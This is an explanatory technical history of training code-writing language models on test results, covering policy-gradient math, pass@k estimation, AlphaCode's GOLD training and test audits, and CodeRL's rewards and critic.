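# Reinforcement learning from test results in code generation, from AlphaCode to repeated-sampling objectives

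## How running a program's tests becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from test results is a method of training language models to write programs. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most models first learn to program by predicting the next token of code that people have written. Reinforcement learning instead uses a score to train the model. The model writes a program, a computer runs it on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and the training procedure raises the probability of programs that passed and lowers the probability of those that failed.

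A score from running a program's tests is a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed procedure computes it and no person or learned model has to judge the answer. Math problems with a single final answer can be scored the same way. Programs can be checked further by running them on many different inputs, though a few inputs rarely cover everything a program may have to handle.

### One problem from sample to score

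HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). One task is to write a function that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting positions from zero. The problem statement includes three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should return 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should return 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should return 0.

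Suppose the model's first program adds up all the numbers in even positions but leaves out the condition about odd numbers. It correctly returns 12 for the first list and 9 for the second, but incorrectly returns 54 for the third. Under the simplest reward, 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, this program gets 0. A second sample includes the missing condition, passes every test and gets 1. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the second program more likely for this problem. This also makes similar programs more likely for similar problems, which is the purpose of the training.

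Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub, solved this problem with probability 0.17 per sample. Codex learned by imitation, and Chen and colleagues ran the tests only to evaluate it. They ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a faulty or malicious program from reaching the host machine or the network, and training on test results needs the same precaution.

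A unit test pairs an input with an expected output or behaviour. The three lists above are example tests, because they appear in the problem statement, where the model can read them. Hidden tests are left out of the statement and used to judge the final program. They matter even on a problem this small. A program could add up the numbers in even positions when the first number is odd and return 0 when it is even. It would pass all three example tests, but on the list 5, 8, 4, 1 it would return 9 instead of 5. If no hidden test covered such a case, the program would be a false pass, a wrong program that passes every test used to judge it, and training would reinforce it as if it were right.

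Comparing outputs also requires that each input have only one correct output. In another HumanEval problem, the program must return the longest string in a list, or the first of them if several tie. Without the tie rule, any of the tied strings would be correct, but a test with one stored output would reject all but one. Problems with several correct outputs need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

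Running tests is necessary because comparing a program's text with a reference solution does not reliably show whether the program is correct. Researchers have scored code by such comparisons, often with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping runs of words. But a correct answer to the list problem is `sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)`, and changing just one character, the last 1 to a 0, makes it add up the even numbers instead. A six-line loop with different variable names shares little text with either version and can still be correct. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's samples, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily on the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

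### From a score to a change in the model

The reward is a single number that doesn't indicate which parameters to change, so training uses the policy gradient to relate the reward to the parameters. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over programs, where π(y | x) is the probability of program y given problem x. Because the model writes one token at a time, π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each token as an action and the test result as the return at the end of the episode.

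Training should raise the expected reward J, which is the reward R(y) of each possible program weighted by its probability:

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

The sum runs over every program the model could write. Differentiating with respect to the parameters gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x)

which nobody can compute, because there are far too many programs. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of a teaching text, sets out the standard way round. The derivative of log π is ∇π divided by π, so ∇π equals π ∇log π. Substituting this in,

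∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over programs drawn from the model itself, so it can be estimated by sampling. Each training step draws some programs, runs the tests, multiplies each program's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, takes the mean, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

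The formula contains no derivative of R, so the tests can be a black box containing a compiler, an operating system and a checker. But the signal is coarse. A program's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward multiplies every token's term by the same amount. When a program passes, a pointless line is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem.

### Baselines

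When rewards are 0 and 1, a failed program's term in the plain formula is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The formula also gives noisy estimates. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage and measures how much better a sample did than the baseline.

Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient as it was. The extra term is b times the average of ∇log π, and that average is

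Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

because probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The argument requires that b not depend on the sample whose reward it adjusts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, describe a common way to meet the condition when there are several samples for one problem: compare each reward with the mean of the others. With ten programs of which two pass, a passing program gets 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, and a failing one gets 0 − 2/9, or −0.22. Subtracting the mean of all ten gives 0.8 and −0.2, the same numbers multiplied by nine tenths, so it only shortens the step. GRPO, the group-based algorithm that became prominent after 2024, builds on this comparison.

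The gain is in variance, the scatter of the estimates around their mean. Write g for the gradient of the log-probability, taking one parameter for simplicity. The mean does not move, so subtracting b changes the variance by

b² E[g²] − 2b E[R g²]

This is negative for any b between zero and twice E[R g²] / E[g²]. The ratio E[R g²] / E[g²] is an average of the reward weighted by g², so the ordinary average reward is a natural choice for b.

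A toy example shows how much a baseline can reduce variance. Suppose a model with one parameter (the log-odds of success) writes the right program with probability 0.2 and a wrong one otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.8 for the right program and −0.2 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is 0.8 one time in five and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 0.16 and a variance of 0.102. With the average reward of 0.2 as the baseline, the estimate is 0.64 for the right program and 0.04 for the wrong one, so the mean is still 0.16 but the variance falls to 0.058. The average reward is a good baseline, but it doesn't always reduce variance. If the same model succeeds nine times in ten, subtracting 0.9 raises the variance from 0.001 to 0.058. OpenAI's text accordingly presents the reduction as something that usually happens in practice.

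### Keeping the updates small

Sampling programs and running tests takes a lot of compute, so taking several steps on the same batch is useful. But the gradient formula holds only for samples from the current policy, and after the first step the samples come from an older one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits this problem by clipping. For each token, PPO takes the ratio of the new probability to the probability at the time of sampling. Once that ratio rises above 1.2 for a good sample, or falls below 0.8 for a bad one, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, while the same objective without a limit averaged −0.39. PPO usually takes its baseline from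 a second network, trained alongside the policy to predict the reward.

A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting gradually away from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It penalizes the model in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found in *Tülu 3*, their paper on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, that a weaker penalty let the model move further from its starting point, and that its average score across all evaluations then typically fell.

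### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed collection of programs, whoever wrote them, while online training uses programs the model writes during training. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 contest-programming system, learned offline from submissions that contest judges had already marked. The policy gradient is online by definition because it averages over the model's own samples.

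Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much it matters that training answers come from a recent version of the model, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it mostly with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one and works on data from any source. They varied how often the copy of the model that generates the answers received the newest parameters. On a test of 500 problems, the starting model scored 47.4 percent. Training on answers generated once, at the start, raised the score to 53.7. Refreshing the generator every hundred updates raised it to 58.9, and the two fully online methods, one of them GRPO, reached 58.7 and 58.1. With standard errors a little above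 one point, the last three figures are indistinguishable. On this evidence, the answers have to come from a fairly recent version of the model, but using the very latest version adds no measurable benefit. The experiment did not include programming problems, so it does not show whether the same interval would work for code.

### Counting success over several attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single sample. The distinction matters because a model that solves a problem once in five tries is much more useful to someone who can test ten samples than to someone who accepts one without testing it. Chen and colleagues took the measure from 2019 work by Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and at least one of a hundred samples was correct for 70.2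 percent.

If a single sample is correct with probability p, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown. Drawing k samples and recording whether any passes gives a very noisy measurement, because each problem yields only a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating p from a larger batch and putting the estimate into the formula gives values that are too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

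Their own estimator draws n samples, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that pass. It then gives

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. Chen and colleagues proved it unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated experiments, by summing over the binomial distribution of c. Walder and Karkhanis give a shorter proof. Pick any k of the n samples. They are k independent samples from the model, so the chance that at least one of them is correct is exactly pass@k. Averaging over all possible choices of k samples cannot change that expected value and makes the estimate steadier. There are C(n, k) such choices, and the ones with no correct program are those drawn entirely from the n − c failures, of which there are C(n − c, k). The fraction of choices containing a success is therefore the formula above. Walder and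 Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator of this kind exists when n is smaller than k.

If two of ten samples for the list problem pass, which is close to Codex's actual rate, the estimate of pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.2. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

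Putting 0.2 into the formula for a known p gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, which would be the true pass@5 if p were 0.2. The estimator can differ from this value on a single batch, but it is right on average over batches. If p is 0.2, some batches of ten contain no correct program and yield an estimate of 0, some contain one and yield 0.5, and some contain three and yield 0.92. Weighted by frequency, the estimates from all possible batches average 0.67. Putting each batch's fraction of correct programs into the formula instead gives an average of 0.59.

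Pass@k can overstate a model's practical performance because it assumes that someone can pick out the correct program. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. A version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5 percent of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests, solved 44.5 percent.

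The best temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is, also differs between pass@1 and pass@k. For a 679-million-parameter Codex, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred. A single attempt should be the model's safest guess, but a hundred attempts are only useful if they include different programs.

### The name and the forerunners

The method was in use before it got its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues coined in November 2024 for the last training stage of Tülu 3. They trained the model with PPO, giving a reward of 10 for a verified answer and 0 for any other, minus a KL penalty in both cases. Their roughly 30,000 training problems covered mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. They did not include code, but cited earlier work that had trained on execution results.

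Early work on training networks with rewards from running their programs used small languages. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, trained a network to turn questions into SQL, the query language of databases. An invalid query scored −2, a valid query with the wrong result −1, and one with the right result +1. They applied the policy gradient only to the query's conditions, because these can appear in any order without changing the result, and imitating one reference query would penalize other correct orderings. The share of queries returning the right result rose from 57.1 to 59.4 percent. *Learning to Generate Structured Queries from Natural Language with Indirect Supervision* (2018) used questions and their answers for training, without reference queries. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*,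 used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer an agent around a grid. Their network was given five input-output examples and received a reward of 1 only if its program also handled a sixth that it had not been shown. Plain REINFORCE lowered accuracy to 68.4 percent, from the 71.9 percent reached by imitation. Computing the expected reward over the most likely programs, instead of over random samples, raised accuracy to 75.7 percent, while the share of programs identical to the reference fell from 39.9 to 8.2 percent.

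That improvement held only for the network's first choice. When Bunel and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the fifty most likely programs was right, the imitation-trained network scored 86.4 percent and the reward-trained network 83.5 percent. The reward-trained network's top candidates had become near-copies of one program, padded with moves that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. An objective that rewards the best program in a set raised the top-fifty score to 85.9 percent, and the first-choice score was also slightly better, at 76.2 percent.

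## 2022: AlphaCode learns from judged submissions and selects among many samples

In a programming contest, competitors have about three hours to write programs for five to ten problems. Each problem statement runs to several paragraphs and includes one or more example tests. A server runs every submission against hidden tests under a time limit and reports whether it passed. Wrong submissions incur a penalty. DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. According to DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), it was the first system to perform at about the level of the median human competitor.

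AlphaCode used test results both in training and when solving new problems. In training, the model learned from human contest submissions and the verdicts judges had reached by running them against hidden tests. Given a new problem, the system ran the model's own programs on the example tests to decide which ones to submit, but the results never changed the model's parameters. Training used an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, so the model received no reward for programs it had written itself.

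### Learning from other people's submissions

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models of 300 million to 41 billion parameters to predict 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. They then fine-tuned the models (continued training them on narrower data) on CodeContests, a dataset they assembled and released. It contains contest problems with human submissions from the contest site Codeforces and earlier collections.

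AlphaCode's problems are much harder than those in HumanEval. One of medium difficulty gives two strings, s and t, and asks whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace instead of some letters. AlphaCode's solution compares the strings from their last letters backward. Where two letters differ, it skips two letters of s, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter also deletes the letter before it. Nothing in the problem statement suggests this procedure, whereas a HumanEval problem usually describes what the function should do.

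CodeContests has 13,328 training problems, each with an average of 493 submissions in C++, 281 in Python and 148 in Java. Only 27 percent of the C++ submissions are correct, compared with just under half in the other two languages. Li and colleagues ran the C++ and Python submissions on the available tests and removed those that passed none or almost none, so the incorrect programs that remained at least partly worked. They also split the data by date, so that every training problem is older than the 117 validation problems, and those are older than the 165 test problems. Submitting one stored solution from each training problem solved 4.1 percent of the validation problems when they split the data at random, and none when they split it by date.

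### Writing the verdict into the prompt

AlphaCode is fine-tuned on both correct and incorrect submissions, using a method called value conditioning. A few lines at the top of each problem statement give the problem's difficulty rating, its topic tags, the programming language, and whether the submission that follows is correct. The model thus learns separate distributions over correct and incorrect submissions for each problem. For new problems, the correctness line is always set to "correct". Without this label, training on every submission would teach the model to write wrong programs, while discarding the incorrect ones would remove almost two thirds of the data.

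Li and colleagues combined this with value prediction, in which a small additional network takes the model's internal representation of a submission as input and learns to classify the submission as correct or incorrect. They added this network to help the main model learn representations that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, and it is not used to write programs.

Value conditioning and a reward can correct different mistakes. The policy gradient with a baseline lowers the probability of the model's own failed programs. In AlphaCode's training, humans wrote all the wrong programs, so if the model tends to make an error that human competitors rarely make, the data may contain no example of that error labeled as wrong.

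### GOLD

AlphaCode's reinforcement learning algorithm is GOLD, short for "generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations". Pang and He (2020) introduced it in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* for tasks such as summarization and translation, where the training data is text that people wrote.

The policy gradient averages over the model's own samples, and human demonstrations come from a different source. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each term by the ratio of two probabilities: the model's probability of producing the demonstrated token, and the probability that the original source would produce it. Strictly, the weight for a token is the product of these ratios for all the tokens up to that point. Pang and He found that such products made training slow and sensitive to its settings, so they kept only the ratio for the token itself, which makes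 the estimate biased but steadier. Nobody knows the source's true probabilities either, so they treated every demonstration as equally likely. The denominator then becomes a constant, which they dropped. What remains is

∇J ≈ Σ P(s) Q(s) ∇log P(s)

where the sum runs over the tokens s in the demonstrations, P(s) is the model's current probability for the token given everything before it, and Q(s) is the reward that follows. Pang and He tried three kinds of reward. AlphaCode uses a variation of the simplest, which gives every demonstration a reward of 1, so Q(s) drops out. The gradient of AlphaCode's loss, which training makes as small as possible, is therefore

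∇L = − Σ P(s) ∇log P(s)

Ordinary imitation has the same formula without the factor P(s), which gives more weight to tokens that are already likely under the model. To keep training stable, Li and colleagues replaced P(s) with the larger of its square root and 0.05. A token with probability 0.81 then gets a weight of 0.9, one with probability 0.04 gets 0.2, and every token with a probability below 0.0025 gets 0.05.

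AlphaCode's training used GOLD because contest problems have many correct solutions and a competitor needs only one. Ordinary imitation penalizes the model heavily for giving any known solution a very low probability, so the model spreads its probability over all of them. This favors recall, or covering everything in the data, but the solve rate depends more on precision, the chance that what the model writes is right.

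Suppose a problem has two standard approaches, the first token of a program reveals which one it takes, and 80 percent of the submissions take approach A. Ordinary imitation trains the model to choose A 80 percent of the time. The square-root weights square the odds of choosing A, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model settles at 94 percent. With the full weight P(s), it keeps moving toward 100 percent. Favoring A more strongly helps if the model can carry out that approach, but hurts on a problem where it keeps getting A wrong and would have succeeded with B.

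Pang and He measured the same trade-off in text generation. On a task of writing questions about a passage, the version of GOLD closest to AlphaCode's raised the BLEU score from 14.2 to 15.0, but it also raised perplexity from 29 to 111. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to human-written text it was not trained on. Li and colleagues saw something similar in an early training run of their one-billion-parameter model. After about 50,000 steps, its loss on validation solutions began to rise, normally a sign of overfitting, but the share of problems it solved kept growing. They suggested that the model was moving probability from unusual solutions to typical ones.

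A weighting like GOLD's later appeared in work on imitation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the gradient of ordinary imitation as a policy gradient and found that it contains a factor of 1/P, which gives low-probability tokens an outsized influence. They canceled this factor by multiplying each token's loss by P, which gives the formula above without the square root or the floor. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model for mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9 to 18.0 percent with ordinary imitation and to 31.6 percent with the weighting. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proved that the weighted loss is a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective than ordinary imitation is, but found that the trained model drifts steadily away from its starting distribution.

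### What later papers credit to AlphaCode

AlphaCode's training uses the judges' verdicts only through the line in the prompt and the auxiliary prediction task. Its gradient includes no test results and no programs that the model wrote. Later papers still cite AlphaCode as a source of reinforcement learning from test results. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) cites it when introducing RLVR for code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, which is a mistake. The same paper also describes AlphaCode as early proof that reinforcement learning works in combination with large-scale sampling and filtering, which is defensible because GOLD is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Other systems introduced training on the test results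 of the model's own programs, beginning with CodeRL, also in 2022.

Pang and He argued for training offline because exploration can produce good texts that differ from the reference, but no available reward function could reliably identify them. This argument is much weaker for programs, because a correct program can pass tests even if it looks nothing like the reference. Online training would still have been difficult in practice, because on average fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's samples passed even the example tests, so most samples in an online run would have received no reward.

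### From a million samples to ten submissions

For a new problem, AlphaCode samples up to a million programs from its model, half in Python and half in C++. The topic tags and difficulty rating in each prompt are random, because contestants do not see the real ones during a contest. Giving each sample its own random tags worked about as well as giving every sample the true tags, which hint at the solution method. With about a thousand samples per problem, the one-billion-parameter model solved 13.5 percent of the validation problems with separate random tags, 13.3 percent with the true tags, and 11.9 percent when all samples for a problem shared one random set.

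The system then runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail, which is about 99 percent of them. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passes. For many others, tens of thousands pass, but AlphaCode can submit only ten.

Li, Choi and colleagues defined a measure for this situation called n@k, the percentage of problems solved when the system draws k samples per problem and submits n of them to the hidden tests. The system can choose which n to submit using only information that a contestant would have. Their main measure was 10@k. Pass@k is the special case in which the system submits every sample, so no method of choosing can score higher for the same k.

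The gap between the two can be wide. Suppose that 1,000 programs pass the example tests for a problem and 50 of them are correct. Pass@k counts the problem as solved, but a random selection of ten of these programs includes a correct one only 40 percent of the time.

Clustering the surviving programs works better than picking among them at random. Many of them differ in their text but do the same thing, and submitting two equivalent programs wastes an attempt. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs from a problem statement. Nobody knows the correct outputs for these inputs, and some of the inputs break the problem's rules, but AlphaCode can still use them to find programs that behave alike. It runs up to 8,192 of the survivors on 50 generated inputs and clusters programs with identical outputs. It then submits one program from the largest cluster, one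 from the next largest, and so on.

If the second model generated the list 5, 8, 4, 1 for the earlier problem about odd numbers in even positions, the false pass would return 9 instead of 5 and go into a separate cluster. Starting with the largest cluster worked best in the experiments. Li and colleagues suggested that this is because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

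### What each component added

Li and colleagues measured the effect of each component by starting with a plain one-billion-parameter model and adding the components one at a time. They fine-tuned at least three models for each setting. The table shows the percentage of validation problems solved with ten submissions.

| Components, added in order | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
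| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Masked language modeling | 6.6 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Tempering | 7.7 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Value conditioning and prediction | 10.6 | 16.6 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
| GOLD | 12.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Clustering | 12.2 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.4 |

Masked language modeling trains the encoder, which reads the problem statement, to fill in missing tokens. Tempering sharpens the model's probabilities during training, which leaves them smoother afterward and reduces overfitting.

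Value training and GOLD, the two components relevant to this history, helped most when there were few samples. With 1,000 samples per problem, value training raised the solve rate from 6.8 to 10.6 percent and GOLD raised it further to 12.4, nearly doubling it in total. With a million samples, the two together added less than two points. GOLD accounted for one of those points, from 23.2 to 24.2 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for those two figures overlap. Clustering, by contrast, made no difference with 1,000 samples but added four points with a million.

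A plausible explanation is that heavy sampling makes up for low probabilities. If the model writes a correct program once in 100,000 tries, a million samples will contain about ten correct ones. Doubling that probability yields more correct programs but seldom makes an unsolved problem solvable, and the harder task is finding the correct programs among those that survive filtering. Each component's contribution may depend on which components were added before it. The experiment also added value conditioning and value prediction together, so their separate effects are unknown.

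### More samples, and a contest against people

The solve rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of samples, though each tenfold increase added fewer points than the last. For the 41-billion-parameter model without clustering, 10@k on the validation problems was 16.9 percent with 1,000 samples, 23.9 percent with 10,000, 28.2 percent with 100,000 and 31.8 percent with a million. Clustering raised the last figure to 34.2 percent, the best result of any single model. With clustering and 100,000 samples, the model solved 29.6 percent of the test problems and 31.8 percent of the validation problems.

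Better models gained more from extra samples. The 9-billion-parameter model matched the larger one at 1,000 samples and trailed it by 1.7 points at a million. Selection mattered just as much. When Li and colleagues submitted ten random samples without filtering, drawing more samples did not help. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate stayed well below pass@k.

The researchers also tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated its participation by submitting programs after the contests had ended and estimating the time penalties as if 7,500 specialized chips had been drawing samples throughout each contest. AlphaCode's average ranking was in the top 54.3 percent. That figure would have been 48.4 percent under the most favorable assumptions about time and 77.2 percent under the least favorable. AlphaCode also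 had a slight advantage on problems with several correct outputs, because the researchers replaced the example output with the one that human solutions most often produced. This affected about five of the problems it solved.

Most of the problems AlphaCode solved were easy. Codeforces ratings run from 800 to 3500, and the hardest problem it solved within ten submissions was rated 1700. Under that limit, it averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem. Without the limit, its average ranking improved to the top 48.8 percent, but it needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem. On one problem, rated only 900, it made 359 wrong submissions before a correct one.

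### Auditing the tests

The Codeforces results depend on the site's own hidden tests, while the CodeContests results depend on the tests in the dataset. The dataset's tests were weak at first, partly because Codeforces does not display long tests in full, so Li and colleagues could not collect them. They read one accepted program for each of 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved. With the tests as first collected, about 12 per problem, 62 percent of these programs had been wrongly accepted.

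The AlphaCode team made new tests by mutating the inputs of existing ones, such as by randomly changing integers or swapping characters in a string. The correct output for a mutated input was unknown, so they ran 30 correct human solutions on it and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output, since a program that always printed that output would pass. The average rose to about 204 tests per problem, and the rate of false passes fell to 4 percent, or two programs in 50.

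In the same inspection, Li and colleagues found false-pass rates of 30 percent for HumanEval and 60 percent for APPS, an earlier collection of 10,000 programming problems. Both rates would probably have been higher with as many samples as they drew for CodeContests, because the more programs a system tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one passes the tests. They drew a million samples per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval.

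Contest problems set time limits so that only efficient algorithms pass, but slow programs could still pass the dataset's tests, which often lacked the large inputs that expose them. In the final dataset, 46 percent of accepted programs should have failed because they were wrong or too slow, down from 88 percent. The headline figure of 34.2 percent is therefore too high by contest standards. The results by difficulty also suggest this. On the validation set, the largest model apparently solved 32 percent of the eight hardest problems but only 8 percent of problems rated 2400 to 2700, which Li and colleagues attributed to slow programs and the small number of problems.

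The tests also rejected some correct programs. About a quarter of the validation problems accept several different outputs, and CodeContests has no checkers for them, so Li and colleagues compared each program's output with the one most human solutions gave. They tried accepting any output that a human solution had produced, but this let through many more wrong programs.

These gaps distorted the measurement of AlphaCode more than its training, because contest judges labeled the training submissions. In systems that reward the model's own programs, such gaps also distort training, a problem that became prominent in 2025 and 2026.

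### AlphaCode 2

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* described a successor with the same basic design. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, in two rounds, still using GOLD as the training objective. The first round used an enlarged CodeContests with about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs, and the second, briefer round used a smaller dataset of higher quality. Varying the training settings produced a family of models, which together sampled up to a million C++ programs per problem. The system used the example tests to remove about 95 percent of the programs, leaving 50,000 on average, then clustered the rest and kept the ten largest clusters.

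Google DeepMind added a scoring model, a second copy of Gemini Pro fine-tuned to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a program is to be correct. The system submitted the highest-scoring program from each of the ten clusters. The report does not describe using these scores to train the models that wrote the programs.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43 percent of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests within ten submissions, compared with 25 percent for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85 percent of the participants. By September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the main university programming contest (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

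AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. Google DeepMind credited Gemini for much of the improvement but published no ablation, so the separate effects of the stronger base model, the better data and the scoring model remain unknown. It judged the system too expensive to operate at scale with a million samples per problem.

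## 2022 to 2024: Models rewarded for the results of running their own code

CodeRL, a 2022 system from Salesforce Research, trained a language model on the results of running its own programs on each problem's tests, whereas AlphaCode's models had learned from programs written by people and marked by contest judges. Four systems that followed by 2024 kept CodeRL's approach but changed the reward, when the model writes its samples, or how they assign credit for a result to individual tokens.

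The main obstacle was that the language models of 2022 rarely wrote a correct program. Three of the five systems trained on APPS, which has 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems, with about 21 tests per problem. Before reinforcement learning, CodeRL's model solved 2 percent of the test problems on its first attempt. With so few correct samples, a pass-or-fail reward would have taught the model very little, so CodeRL gave different rewards for different kinds of failure.

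### CodeRL's rewards and its critic

Le and colleagues chose four reward values by rule of thumb:

- −1.0 if the program does not compile
- −0.6 if it compiles but crashes when run
- −0.3 if it runs but fails at least one test
- +1.0 if it passes every test

The baseline is the reward of the program the model writes by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A sample's return is its reward minus this baseline.

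Consider again the problem of adding up the odd numbers in even positions. Suppose the greedy program leaves out a closing bracket, so it does not compile and scores −1.0. A random sample runs but adds up every number in an even position, so it fails a test and scores −0.3. The sample's return is

−0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7

and the update makes this wrong program more likely. Le and colleagues intended this, because it lets the model explore imperfect programs as long as they beat the baseline. The effect disappears as the model improves. Once the greedy program also runs and fails a test, the same sample gets a return of 0. Once the greedy program is correct, the sample gets −1.3.

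A single return for the whole program is a blunt signal, since one misplaced space can break a Python program that is otherwise right. CodeRL's critic, a second and smaller language model, spreads the return unevenly over the tokens. The critic learns to read a problem and a program and to predict which of the four outcomes the tests will produce. During the update, it estimates at each token the probability of the outcome that actually occurred, and this probability scales the token's part of the gradient:

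∇J ≈ (R(y) − R(g)) Σ q(t) ∇log π(t)

Here y is the sample, g is the greedy program, π(t) is the model's probability for token t given the tokens before it, and q(t) is the critic's estimate at that token. Suppose the critic estimates the probability of a failed test as 0.4 early in the sample above, and as 0.9 where the condition about odd numbers should have appeared. The tokens at those two points get weights of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

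When the return is negative, this weighting puts most of the penalty on the tokens that signal the failure. In this example the return is positive, so the weighting gives the most reinforcement to the tokens that most clearly signal a failed test. Because q(t) depends on the sampled token, the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged no longer applies, and the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward.

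Le and colleagues trained the system in three stages. They first fine-tuned the model on human solutions for up to ten passes through the data. They then sampled programs from it, ran the tests, and trained the critic on the results, using the human solutions as examples of passing programs. Finally, they trained the model on the reward objective and on further imitating human solutions, weighting the two equally.

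### Where CodeRL's gains came from

CodeRL used a 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5, Salesforce's open model for code. On APPS, it scored 2.69 percent at pass@1, 6.81 percent at pass@5 and 20.98 percent at pass@1000. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, scored 1.82, 3.08 and 17.63 percent after imitation training on the same problems.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only a small part of that lead. Better pretraining had already raised CodeT5's pass@1 from 1.30 to 2.00. The headline figures also include Critic Sampling, which generates the final answers by running a batch of programs on the example tests, keeping promising beginnings of those that pass, and having the model rewrite what follows. If every program fails, a separate repair model first tries to fix the most promising one, so a "pass@1" measured this way is not the success rate of a single sample. Without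 Critic Sampling, pass@1000 was 17.78, about the same as GPT-J's.

In ablations that isolate the effect of the reward, Le and colleagues left out Critic Sampling and used beam search, which looks for the most probable programs instead of sampling at random.

| Training after the first round of imitation | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| More imitation only | 1.50 | 2.26 |
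| Reward only | 1.64 | 2.56 |
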